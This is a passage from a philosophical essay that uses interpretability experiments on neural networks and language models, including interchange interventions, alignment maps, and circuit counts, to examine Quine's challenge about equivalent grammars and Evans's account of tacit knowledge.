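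Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms and made 100 networks for each. Four sort the list and compare it with the correct sequence. The other two count, because ten numbers drawn from ten possibilities must include all of them if none repeats. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

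This pattern resembles level 1.5. The sorting algorithms differ in their steps but draw on the same fact about sorted lists, and the counting algorithms draw on a different fact. But the score measures how similar the networks' representations are, and networks can draw on the same information without representing it similarly. Across the eight sentences about rain, neither value that the left-first network holds after its first step correlates with either value in the right-first network. A linear comparison of those states would find no similarity, even though both networks use the same rule.

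The method has a similar limit with language models. Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. Earlier studies found that the families use different circuits for this task. The low score between families fits that finding, but we cannot tell from it whether the two circuits draw on different information.

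Another experiment compared how GPT-2 identifies parts of speech with how it predicts the next token. The average score was 0.48 for all tokens, and significantly higher for closing brackets and the punctuation that ends sentences. This is some evidence that predicting those tokens has more in common with a grammatical task. To find out whether the model uses the same grammatical information for both tasks, an experimenter would have to change that information and measure the effect on each.

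### When do two systems draw on the same information?

Level 1.5 depends on what it means to draw on information. Pereplyotchik argues, against the philosopher Michael Devitt, that a parser can draw on implicit representations "as data". A parser could therefore draw on a rule that isn't written down inside it. A sceptic might reply that a system's results can always conform to a rule even if nothing in the system embodies it. The results of the table of eight sentences conform to the rule for "not" in this way.

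It is hard to exclude the table by looking only at the content of its information. Because the language has only eight sentences, the table's eight entries are together logically equivalent to the rule that a sentence denies rain if and only if it has an odd number of "not"s. If logically equivalent information counted as the same information, the table would draw on the rule, and level 1.5 would fail to make the distinction that made it useful.

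We could reply that the table has the information in eight pieces, while the left-first network has it in one. For this, we need a way to count pieces of information inside a system, and counting causes seems the natural way. Davies's mirror constraint does this by requiring a common causal source wherever derivations share an axiom. The constraint does not fix the order of the steps or the form in which the system stores the axiom, so it belongs at roughly level 1.5. The left-first and right-first networks both meet it for the rule about "not", because each uses one component whenever it applies the rule.

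The two standards can still lead to different verdicts. Suppose we give the left-first network a separate copy of the component for each step, much as many language models have separate weights for each layer. If we change only the first copy so that two "not"s count as one, 110 changes from affirming rain to denying it, but 101 and 011 still affirm it. 111 also changes, from denying rain to affirming it, because the first copy reduces the first two "not"s to one, which the second copy then cancels with the third.

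At both steps, this network draws on the fact that two "not"s cancel, so it seems reasonable to attribute that information to it at level 1.5. But no single standing state explains all the performances that depend on the rule, so the network does not tacitly know the rule by Evans's criterion. As with the parser that has two copies of the noun-phrase rule, the information in the rule helps explain what the network does, but the best causal description has two narrower rules instead of one general rule.

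## Can the test choose between grammars that yield the same sentences?

One general rule can produce exactly the same sentences as two narrower rules. So to attribute the general rule to a speaker, we need evidence beyond the sentences the speaker produces and accepts. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, complained that linguists had not explained what this evidence could be.

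### Rules that fit and rules that guide

Quine imagined boys at two Danish schools who learn English from different systems of grammar. One system draws heavily on the Latin grammarians, and the other is a streamlined version by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The systems are extensionally equivalent, meaning they define the same infinite set of well-formed sentences, and the boys end up sounding alike. Both systems fit what every boy says, in that they describe it correctly, but each guides only the boys who learned it. For Quine, guiding is causal, and a rule guides only people who know it and can state it. Neither system guides native speakers, although both fit their speech.

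Chomsky's linguistics needs rules that guide native speakers who cannot state them. Quine agreed that speakers must have some unconscious habit of building sentences from parts, since they can produce endlessly many. But he questioned whether one set of rules is the speaker's own and another set that yields the same sentences is not. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. Asking speakers which division is real would not help, because we still lack a test that would give the question a meaning.

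Quine left open whether anything makes one grammar rather than the other the speaker's own, though philosophers often read him as charging that nothing does. He allowed that an inquiry might convince him once linguists had clarified their criteria, and he suggested looking at which inferences speakers accept. He borrowed an example from Peter Geach for another purpose, but it shows how this could work. "The philosopher whose most eminent pupil was Plato was bald" contains the words "Plato was bald", but nobody who understands the sentence would infer from it that Plato was bald. This counts against a grammar that treats those three words as a unit, but it does not help us choose between grammars that agree on all such inferences.

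Johnson and Lepore point out in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence* that anyone can rewrite a finite grammar in infinitely many ways, so there are always more rivals. For example, we can replace the rule S → NPsg VPsg with S → X and X → NPsg VPsg, and add as many more idle steps as we like. They also distinguish the challenge to show that there could be evidence for a grammar over its equivalents from the challenge to show that such evidence exists. If hypnosis made people write down their grammar in some possible world, that would meet only the first challenge. They think the demand for actual evidence is closer to what Quine intended.

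### Chomsky's reply

Chomsky answered that linguistics faces only the ordinary problem of underdetermination, in which the available evidence fits several theories but one of them may still be right. Hornstein (1998) describes this reply in *Noam Chomsky*. Chomsky first aimed it at Quine's broader thesis that translation is indeterminate, meaning that there is no right choice to make. He thought that Quine reached indeterminacy only by assuming that children learn language through conditioning and a simple innate sense of similarity. Chomsky found no evidence for this assumption, and without it a linguist choosing between grammars is in the same position as a physicist choosing between theories.

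Chomsky (2007), in *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine*, says that a grammar generates structured expressions and that the strings of words are only a by-product. Two grammars that generate the same strings but divide ABC differently therefore differ in what he wants to explain. He also accepts evidence from any source, including language acquisition, aphasia, neuroscience and biochemistry. Higginbotham (1982), in *Noam Chomsky's Linguistic Theory*, notes that this research programme depends on there being a fact about whether a person has a given grammar.

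The reply is convincing, since a lack of decisive behaviour does not show that there is nothing to discover, but it does not supply the criterion that Quine requested. Two grammars can assign the same structures and still use different rules to derive them, so the criterion must specify which facts about the speaker would favour one grammar over the other. Evans offered such facts when he appealed to patterns of acquisition and loss. Johnson and Lepore report that he also mentioned how speakers perceive the structure of sentences.

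### What a swap adds to behaviour

Interventions on a network can settle some cases that behaviour cannot. In the language about rain, the left-first network groups the three slots for "not" (A, B and C) as AB and C, while the right-first network groups them as A and BC. Both groupings give the same sentences with the same meanings.

To test for the left grouping, we replace the base's combined result for slots 1 and 2 with the source's. The predicted output combines the source's result with the base's third slot. The left-first network gives the predicted output for all 64 pairs of a base and a source. The right-first network gives it for exactly half of them, whatever alignment map we use after its first step. After that step, the network is in the same state for bases 000 and 011, so a swap from the same source produces the same output for both. The left grouping predicts opposite outputs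 because their third slots differ, so the network matches the prediction for exactly one of the two. The other six bases form three similar pairs.

One network can also pass the test for both groupings. Suppose a network computes the answer by three routes, using the left grouping, the right grouping and a table. Its output is "no rain" if an odd number of the three results are "no rain". Without intervention, the results all agree, so the output is correct. If we swap the left route's result for slots 1 and 2, the other two routes still agree and cancel out, so the output matches the left route's final result, as the left grouping predicts. The same holds for the right grouping if we swap the right route's result for slots 2 and 3.

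| Network | Score for the left grouping | Score for the right grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Left-first | 100% | 50% |
| Right-first | 50% | 100% |
| Three-route | 100% | 100% |

We have all the evidence about the three-route network. It uses both groupings, and if we fix either swapped result at 0, it misinterprets half the sentences. The doctrine that Quine attacked requires one division of ABC to be right and the other wrong, but both are right about this network.

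### A difference of one axiom

Davies's 1987 example is harder because its two theories also agree on how every sentence divides into parts. They differ only in whether combination has its own axiom or is built into the ten predicate axioms. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning* points out that explicitly knowing one of these theories would be quite different from explicitly knowing the other. If tacit knowledge is to resemble knowledge at all, tacitly knowing one should also differ from tacitly knowing the other.

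Davies answered that speakers who embodied the two theories would revise them differently, and we can build this difference into two networks. Each network represents polarity as a number, which is +1 for "is" and −1 for "is not". One network has a single weight that supplies the polarity for every sentence, while the other has a separate polarity weight for each predicate. All these weights are set to +1.

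Interchange interventions cannot distinguish these networks. The polarity is +1 on every sentence, so swapping it between two sentences replaces +1 with +1. Changing a weight to −1 does distinguish them, because it reverses a hundred sentences in the first network and ten in the second. The difference between the theories is therefore a causal fact that an experimenter can discover, but not by swapping in values from other sentences.

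### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether only one explanation of a network meets the usual criteria. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. The component that combines two "not"s in the language about rain computes the same function.

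They began with the method that starts from an algorithm. For each algorithm, they tried every subset of neurons as a location for its intermediate logic gates and kept the mappings with an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. They counted a mapping only if no other perfect mapping assigned a wider range of activations to the gates. With just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 such mappings, including some for each algorithm.

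The other method starts from a circuit, a part of the network that does the task by itself. Méloux and colleagues ran every candidate circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that matched each neuron in these circuits. The circuits had an average of 535.8 complete interpretations, or 45,543 altogether.

A single neuron can match several logic gates, depending on which activations the researcher counts as 1. Suppose a neuron computes 0.4a + 0.6b from binary inputs a and b. Its value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only a is 1, 0.6 when only b is 1, and 1 when both are 1. If every value above 0.2 counts as 1, the neuron computes "or". With a threshold of 0.8 it computes "and", and with a threshold of 0.5 it copies b. Each choice may also require matching later neurons to different gates.

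The matching rule for circuits resembles Lorenz and Tull's mechanism-level requirement. So requiring both the mechanisms and the effects of swaps to match does not guarantee a unique algorithm, at least when the experimenter can set the thresholds freely and remove the rest of the network.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches with other logic gates and with hidden layers of two to five neurons. As the layers grew, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms, and from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search skipped the densest circuits.

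Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. In a bigger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. A language model is much larger than these networks but also has much more to learn, so it is hard to say whether it would have more explanations or fewer.

These results complicate Chomsky's comparison with physics. The experimenters could read every weight and try every candidate within their limits, so the ambiguity came from criteria that many explanations satisfy, not from a shortage of data. This supports Quine's demand for clearer criteria. But there may still be a fact about how the network works, because other interventions might exclude many of the candidates. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network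 and to justify leaving any component out, and they doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would be enough. They also mention that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different entities but make the same predictions, so physics does not always provide a unique account either.

XOR is also an unusually weak test. Apart from the noise added in training, it has only four inputs, and so only sixteen pairs of a base and a source. A grammar allows far more pairs, and some will distinguish algorithms that XOR cannot. The counts also treat two explanations as incompatible if they posit different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. The two groupings in the three-route network therefore count as incompatible, although the network uses both. We need to separate rival algorithms from different descriptions of one process to find out how many of the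 counted explanations really disagree.

### One intermediate variable or two

Two algorithms for the hierarchical equality task are clearly not rivals. The full algorithm computes whether each pair matches (Y1 and Y2) and compares the results. If we replace Y2 in its last step with x3 = x4, we get an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is Y1. Every swap of Y1 has the same predicted output in both algorithms, so a network that passes for the full algorithm must also pass for the shorter one. This is why both did so well on Geiger and colleagues' trained network. The shorter algorithm is a coarsening of the full one, and the two are compatible as long as we treat the shorter one as an incomplete description. They would become rivals if we added the claim that the network never computes Y2 separately.

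More generally, two algorithms are compatible if a single finer algorithm also passes the test and we can derive both from it by this kind of substitution. The left and right groupings are compatible in the three-route network because we can derive each from the full description of its three routes. An experimenter can check for such a finer algorithm by swapping the variables of both algorithms at once.

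Even harmless coarsening limits what we can conclude about a grammar. Passing a test with Y1 alone is no evidence for Y2. Likewise, passing a test for the subject's number does not show that a network has a state for any other part of the grammar.

Two algorithms become real rivals when they disagree about what depends on what. Suppose one algorithm computes Y1 and, separately, the complete answer W, and its output copies W. Changing Y1 does not affect this algorithm's output, but it always reverses the output of the full algorithm. No finer algorithm could yield both predictions for the same change.

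Yet one network can pass the test for both if we use different alignment maps. In the hand-built network for triangles and squares, p is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it does not, and q is defined the same way for the second pair. The network answers True if p and q are equal. We test the full algorithm by swapping p and leaving q alone. We test its rival by describing the same state with p and w, where w = |p − q|, and swapping p while leaving w alone.

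Suppose p is 0 and q is 1 on the base, and p is 1 and q is 0 on the source. If we swap p alone, both values become 1 and the network outputs True, as the full algorithm predicts. If we swap p but hold w at 1, q has to become 0 and the network outputs False, as the rival predicts. Both tests succeed for every pair because the "swap of Y1" is a different physical change in each test.

These two algorithms would be two notations for the same facts if every map were equally acceptable. But Evans's criterion requires us to say which separate states a system has. In this network, q has its own pair of neurons, while w has none until a later layer combines p and q. That difference is a reason to prefer the full algorithm, but it can't be seen from the scores alone.

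### Which redescriptions are harmless?

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove a theorem about which redescriptions of a network leave an abstraction intact. They divide the coordinates of a representation into blocks and match each block to one variable of the algorithm. A redescription is guaranteed to preserve every abstraction built on those blocks if and only if it has two parts:

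1. It changes the coordinates inside each block in a way that we can reverse, without mixing blocks.
2. It may then rearrange the coordinates, provided that we keep track of which ones belong to which variable.

One of their examples shows what goes wrong when a redescription mixes blocks. Let x1 and x2 be variables that can each be 0 or 1, each in its own block. The new coordinates are y1, which is 1 if x1 and x2 differ and 0 otherwise, and y2, which equals x2. Setting x1 to 0 then means copying y2 into y1, so the intervention no longer sets a variable to a constant. Recovering x1 also requires both y1 and y2. Replacing q with w in the equality network mixes two blocks in the same way.

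The theorem removes some apparent disagreements about grammar. If two experimenters find the subject's grammatical number in the same two-dimensional subspace but choose different axes, they have found the same variable. The guarantee covers all abstractions on the chosen blocks, so a redescription that mixes blocks must break at least one of those abstractions, though not necessarily the one we care about.

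But Zaghw and colleagues assume what a critic like Quine would dispute. They start with a correct, exact abstraction and a fixed division into blocks, and they consider only deterministic models and interventions that set whole blocks. The theorem shows what we may change once we have decided that p and q are the blocks, but not whether to choose p and q or p and w.

Their experiment is similarly limited. They trained eleven autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their inputs, on artificial data. Five reconstructed the data accurately, and edits to a concept in one of these had nearly the intended effect when transferred to the other four. But the networks' architecture matched the way the data were made, and they used labelled examples to identify the blocks. They could not count on either condition in a language model.

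### Comparing a network with a model of each grammar

Experimenters could also try to choose between rival grammars with Sun and Toneva's method, which compares the internal representations of two networks. They could build one reference network for each grammar and see which one a trained network resembles.

In one respect, this method suits Quine's problem better than it suits level 1.5. It would separate the left-first and right-first networks even though they draw on the same information, which is what we want if we are asking how the network groups the slots. But a reference network must also use a particular parser, so a poor match could mean that the trained network uses the same grammar with a different parser.

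Sun and Toneva prove necessary and sufficient conditions for equivalence in terms of how similar the networks' representations are. Their definition of an interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction, because a definition without one has pathological consequences. In practice, their method also depends on knowing a network's circuit. They create variants by altering components outside the circuit, and they assume that these changes preserve the interpretation and can reach all its other implementations. But the XOR network had 85 perfect circuits, so a component outside one circuit may be inside another. The ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found can therefore return when an experimenter decides which components are unimportant.

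### Where this leaves Quine's problem

Interventions narrow the problem considerably. The left-first and right-first networks agree on every sentence and every meaning, but no alignment map lets the right-first network pass the test for the left grouping after its first step. So whether a network uses AB and C or A and BC can be a causal fact, even if the network cannot state any rule. This is the intermediate kind of guidance that Quine found obscure. Davies's two theories differ in a similarly definite way, although we have to change weights to see the difference.

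We no longer have to choose between grammars on the basis of sentences alone, but we still have to choose how to divide a network's states into variables. For the equality network, this choice determines whether the output depends on Y1. More swaps would not help us choose, because each algorithm already passes every swap under its own map.

Quine raised a similar difficulty about the claim that all languages have subjects and predicates. A linguist can translate English sentences into another language and label the translations of the English subjects as subjects. But then it is unclear whether the linguist has found subjects in that language or imposed them through translation. An alignment map is also a translation, from a network's activations into the variables of a grammar. If the map is flexible enough, the noun phrases that an experimenter finds in a network may come from the map.

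## Can any grammar be aligned with any network?

Philosophers of computing have long debated whether any physical object can count as running any program under a suitable description. Alignment maps raise a similar worry, because a map may create the structure it seems to find.

### Rocks, walls and programs

In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) illustrates the argument with a rock and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, so we can label the states it passes through in seven successive minutes s1 to s7. We then define A as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B as "s2, s4 or s6". By these definitions, the rock goes through ABABABA, like the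 automaton. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, similarly suggested that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in its molecules' movements has the same form as the program.

Chalmers replied that an implementation must also behave correctly in situations that did not arise. If its surroundings had been slightly different, the rock might not have gone from A to B. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives much the same answer to the idea that the shadow of a falling leaf performs a computation.

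But Chalmers found that this requirement excludes too little. Consider a device that always outputs 0, keeps a record of its inputs, and has a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. Another machine tests whether each input is prime, then outputs 0 regardless. The device's record determines which state the second machine would be in, so we can pair each record with that state, and the device then counts as testing for primes. Chalmers solved this by using automata whose states have several parts, and requiring each part to correspond to a distinct region of the physical system and vary independently of the others.

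Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. He thought a deeper problem would remain, because a physical process counts as manipulating symbols only relative to an observer who interprets it.

Interchange interventions meet much of Chalmers's demand because they test what a network would do if one part of its state were different. But distributed alignment search (DAS) drops the requirement of distinct regions, since the parts it intervenes on are coordinates that the alignment map determines.

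### The theorem and its assumptions

Sutter and colleagues prove that the test excludes almost nothing if we allow every invertible alignment map. For any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, there is a map under which every interchange intervention gives the same result in the network as in the algorithm. This includes interventions on several variables at once and interventions whose source values result from earlier swaps.

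1. Countable inputs. We can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This is true of sentences, because each is a finite string of words from a finite vocabulary.
2. No lost information. Two different inputs never put a layer into the same state. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds with probability 1 for a transformer (the usual kind of language model) with random weights, if its numbers have unlimited precision.
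3. Reachable outputs. For every layer and every possible output, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that output. No actual input needs to produce this setting. Some language models have words that they can never rank first, but this seems to be rare.
4. Enough room. The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
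5. Correct answers. Without interventions, the network gives the same output as the algorithm for every input.

The fifth assumption limits which grammars the theorem covers. A network that accepts "The authors near the senators is here" does not align with a parser that rejects it. But if two grammars generate the same sentences, a network that classifies all of them correctly can align with a parser for either grammar, and also with a list of the sentences.

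The assumption about room also limits which parsers the theorem covers. If each step of a parser depends on the one before, each step needs a later layer. A network with a fixed number of layers therefore has too few for long sentences if the parser's chain of steps keeps growing with sentence length. Strictly speaking, the theorem covers such a parser only for sentences up to some length.

### How the map does the work

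The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. For example, suppose we want to align Network A with the compositional algorithm. Network A has one hidden unit for each of Evans's hundred sentences, and it outputs the truth condition of the sentence whose unit has an activation above 0.5.

1. Number the sentences. Let *Fa* be number 1 and *Gb* number 12.
2. Give each ordinary state of the layer a code that repeats its number in every coordinate. With two coordinates, the state for *Fa* becomes (1, 1) and the state for *Gb* becomes (12, 12). Assign the first coordinate to the object and use the second as a spare.
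3. Swap the first coordinate from *Gb* into *Fa*. The result is (12, 1), a mixed code that no sentence produces by itself.
4. Work out the algorithm's prediction for this code. Sentence 12 has the name *b*, which denotes Harry, and sentence 1 has the predicate *F*. The prediction is therefore "Harry is bald".
5. Choose a state of the layer that makes the network answer "Harry is bald", and stipulate that the map turns (12, 1) back into this state. For example, we can set the unit for *Fb* to 0.9 and all the other units to 0.

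The map has to be invertible, so no two codes can share a state. There are 99 mixed codes for which the algorithm predicts "Harry is bald", one for each combination of a source with *b* and a base with *F*, except *Fb* with itself. We can give each code a different value of the *Fb* unit between 0.5 and 1. A real network also has infinitely many states for each output, because a small enough change to its activations does not change the output.

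In the general proof, the codes are real numbers chosen so that each coordinate alone identifies the layer's state. This is possible because the layer has only countably many states, and there are uncountably many real numbers to choose from. Each coordinate therefore contains everything about the input, including the value of every variable in the algorithm, so the coordinate for the object does not separate the name from the rest of the sentence.

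The combining also happens in the map. Someone has to run the algorithm in step 4 to find out which state to choose in step 5, and the network only needs to have a state for each answer. We could just as easily align Network A with an absurd algorithm that stores the name and compares it with the name in the input. This algorithm gives the correct truth condition if the names match and answers "John is bald" if they differ. The names always match in an ordinary run, so it gives the right answer for all hundred sentences. To align it with the network, we stipulate that (12, 1) turns into a state in which the unit for *Fa* is at 0.9.

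### Passing the test without being able to do the task

An experimenter might never find a map that has been proved to exist, so Sutter and colleagues repeated the DAS experiments with more flexible maps. They replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network, which can run backwards to turn an edited description back into activations. They measured interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) on new examples.

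Their first task was hierarchical equality. With a rotation, the algorithm that computes both equality relations scored well in the first layer and much worse in the third, as in the original experiments. With the flexible map, it scored close to 100% in every layer. The drop under rotation therefore doesn't show that the relations are available early and disappear later, as an experimenter who used only rotations might conclude.

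The flexible map also achieved an IIA above 80% on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task. These networks do not meet the theorem's fifth assumption. The map must have supplied most of what the algorithm needed, because the networks do not give the right answers on their own.

Sutter and colleagues found a more striking result in language models. They tested four sizes of Pythia, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, on texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated as the giver. It then predicts the other name. Only the two larger models learn the task, but all four reached near-perfect IIA with random weights. The flexible map also aligned the algorithm with the two smaller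 models after full training, though less accurately.

Sutter and colleagues followed the scores for the largest model through training. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps, but the most flexible map scored near-perfectly at every stage, even before training. A rotation came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did. This suggests that rotations are more informative about what a model has learned, an intuition they share but could not justify formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may add something that the model lacks.

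### When the experimenters know the right algorithm

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew in advance which algorithm a network used. The task has three pairs of objects. The answer is True if the objects match in both the first and second pairs, or in both the second and third pairs. One algorithm checks these two conditions separately, so it checks the second pair twice. The other algorithm checks the second pair once, and separately checks whether at least one of the other pairs matches. The two algorithms always give the same answer.

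They trained some networks to use one algorithm and some to use the other, by rewarding correct answers after swaps of particular neurons in the second layer. With a rotation, the algorithm a network had learned scored almost perfectly in that layer. The rival algorithm scored about 0.75 in networks trained to check the second pair twice, and about 0.65 in networks trained to check it once. With the flexible map, the rival did almost as well as the learned one in both groups of networks.

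The difference between the algorithms was real, since the experimenters had put it there. A rotation detected it, but the more flexible map did not. So if a flexible map fails to separate two equivalent grammars, that is no reason to think that nothing in the network separates them.

Limiting the maps would solve the problem only if we knew that the limit matched how networks store information, and some networks demonstrably store it non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A strict limit may miss what a network does, but without a limit the test can find anything. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even some linear maps can imitate a variable by combining causally unrelated features.

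### A map that exists but is hard to learn

None of the maps that Sutter and colleagues tried could align the trained hierarchical equality networks with the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object. The algorithm's IIA stayed near the chance level of 50%, even with the flexible map.

The theorem implies that a perfect map exists if its assumptions hold, so the researchers checked whether the network had lost information that the map needed. They ran 1.28 million random inputs through the network and found no two that produced the same hidden state. They repeated this with ten random seeds and got the same result. As far as they could tell, the network had kept the information.

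When the map was trained on 1.28 million examples, IIA did not rise above 0.55 even on those examples. With only 1,000 training examples, IIA on them exceeded 0.99. The map could memorise a thousand cases, but it was apparently too small to represent the complicated function that the proof describes.

The distances between hidden states help to explain why. In the first layer, the closest states that agreed on both equality relations were about 0.0006 apart, while the closest states that disagreed on at least one were about 0.011 apart. The network had nearly merged inputs that differed only in which objects they contained. Any difference, however small, is enough for the theorem, because its map can send neighbouring points to completely different places. A map learned from examples cannot easily do this. The failure is therefore evidence that the network has almost discarded the identity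 of the objects.

The name-prediction task showed a similar gap when the researchers trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. With separate sets of names, the researchers could no longer align the algorithm with the largest Pythia model when its weights were random. With the fully trained model, the flexible map still scored perfectly and a rotation did reasonably well.

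The map for the random model had thus learned something about particular names, while the map for the trained model could rely on a distinction already present in the model for any name. This makes the near-perfect scores in random models less alarming, but a flexible map can still mislead. On the hierarchical equality task, the objects were random vectors, so the test examples contained new ones, yet random networks still passed more than 80% of the time. A map with enough capacity can learn a general rule as well as memorise cases, and its success on new examples may then reflect what the map has learned.

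### Thin implementation and good explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and regard it as a stronger version of Putnam's argument. Their account of implementation allows a network to be re-described before we match it to an algorithm. They keep this permissive definition but deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. They could instead have allowed only "natural" maps, but Chalmers had already doubted that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states.

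Their reason for keeping it comes from the interventionist theory of causal explanation, which holds that explaining something means knowing what would happen if we changed its causes. Even a contrived alignment map provides this knowledge, because it specifies a change to the network for each change to the algorithm, and the outcomes agree. We can also change one variable and leave the others alone. Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to older results in control theory, in which an agent's successful behaviour implies that it contains some corresponding internal structure, but not what that structure looks like.

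On their view, a contrived map gives no guidance beyond the cases used to build it. We usually want an explanation to cover inputs we have not tried, tasks without sharp boundaries, and what a system will do after it learns more. Suppose a child correctly judges whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, and we explain this by the algorithm that computes both equality relations. If the child can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the explanation predicts success when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the state we took to represent sameness represents, at best, sameness of faces.

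Such predictions depend on how the system implements the algorithm, because an arrow has to produce the right value in the same internal state that faces do. Geiger and colleagues expect this only if the algorithm uses states that are "native to how the system works". They do not give a general test for whether a state is native, and they think the appropriate maps may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

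The reply is consistent with the experiment that used new names, in which the contrived alignment failed and the one with the trained model held up. Geiger and colleagues also stress that Sutter and colleagues had difficulty learning the maps that the theorem guarantees. They had this difficulty with the algorithm that stores the first object, but not with most of the others, for which flexible maps worked even in random networks. The difficulty of finding a map therefore does little to rule out spurious ones.

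### Could Evans accept this?

Evans could not accept the permissive definition as an account of tacit knowledge. Under a free map, Network A implements the compositional theory, so a speaker who had learned the hundred sentences by rote would tacitly know that *a* denotes John. Putnam argued similarly about the mind that if a system implements every automaton that matches its behaviour, then having a certain internal organisation is just behaving as if one had it. Evans introduced his causal requirement to keep the two distinct.

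The contrived map also sends every mixed code to a state that the network never enters while processing a sentence. A successful swap therefore shows how the later layers respond to an artificial state, but it doesn't show what causes a speaker's ordinary understanding, which is what Evans asked about.

The further demand for prediction is closer to Evans's view, because he counted the understanding of new sentences as evidence for a shared state. For Evans, as for Geiger and colleagues, a failed prediction about a new sentence would count against the compositional theory.

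Geiger and colleagues disagree with Evans about cases where no new sentences remain to test. Suppose two speakers have mastered all hundred sentences, one by rote and the other through twenty states. If we are interested only in one precisely specified behaviour of one system at one time, Geiger and colleagues find it hard to see what more we could demand than the permissive kind of explanation. Evans demanded more even here. He held that the two speakers already differ, whether or not anyone tests them on anything else.

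Geiger and colleagues could reply that the speakers would differ after further learning. This is Davies's evidence from revision, and it is a reason to prefer the list theory for the rote learner. But a theory can make good predictions even where there is no common cause. For example, a theory with a single axiom for *a* would correctly predict how a speaker with Thornton's rewriting device revises, although that speaker has no state for *a*.

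The same problem arises for rules of combination. The network that applies the rule for "not" through two copies of one component fails Evans's criterion, even though the general rule predicts its answers for every sentence, including sentences it has never processed. Accurate prediction is a good reason to look for a common cause, but it does not establish that one exists.

Evans could use the idea of native states if we defined them causally, as states that the system relies on in ordinary processing. This would rule out the states that the proof assigns to mixed codes. It would not by itself show that one state serves all the sentences with *a*, because Network C relies on its unit for John in every ordinary run even though it stores each sentence separately before activating that unit.

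The theorem has little effect on Evans's other evidence, because it concerns swaps of activations in a network with fixed weights. Removing one hidden unit from Network A makes it lose one sentence, and redescribing its activations cannot raise that number to ten. An experimenter could still group the ten units for sentences with *a*, call them one state, and remove them together. Wright worried about counting states this generously, but here at least the count can be checked, because the ten units can also fail one at a time, which a single state could not do.

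## Which limits on alignments have been proposed, and do they work?

If an unrestricted alignment map makes the test trivial, the test needs a limit on which alignments count. A good limit would exclude the map that lets Network A pass but still admit any accurate description of what a network does. Researchers have tried restricting the maps, comparing the results with cases that should fail, and restricting the states that a swap may create. They have also removed the parts that a map picks out to see whether the network needs them.

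### Allowing only linear maps

Alignments are usually limited to rotations or other linear maps. This limit relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store information in subspaces of their activations. One argument for the limit is that a neuron computes a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so it can read a variable in one step if the variable lies along a single direction. A linear map should therefore find the information that later layers can use most easily.

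Limiting alignments to linear maps does some good. No linear map lets Network A pass, and rotations distinguished the two algorithms that Sutter and colleagues had trained into their networks. But networks compute non-linear functions, so they may not store everything linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite several apparent exceptions. For example, Csordás and colleagues (2024) found that recurrent networks use non-linear representations to store sequences, and Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that language models use trigonometry to add numbers.

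A small example shows how a linear search can miss a variable that a network uses. Suppose a network that writes French stores a noun's number and gender together in one activation. The activation is 0 for masculine singular, 1 for feminine singular, 2 for masculine plural and 3 for feminine plural. Later layers round it to the nearest whole number and choose *petit*, *petite*, *petits* or *petites*, the four forms of the word for "small". If nothing else in the layer varies with the noun, a swap under a linear map can only add some fixed multiple k of the difference between source and base. We want to swap number and leave gender alone:

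- With a feminine singular base (1) and a masculine plural source (2), the result should be feminine plural (3). The swap adds k, so k must be more than 1.5.
- With a masculine singular base (0) and a feminine singular source (1), the number is the same, so the result should stay at 0. Here k must be less than 0.5.

No value of k meets both requirements, although the network clearly uses the noun's grammatical number. A failed linear search is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a variable.

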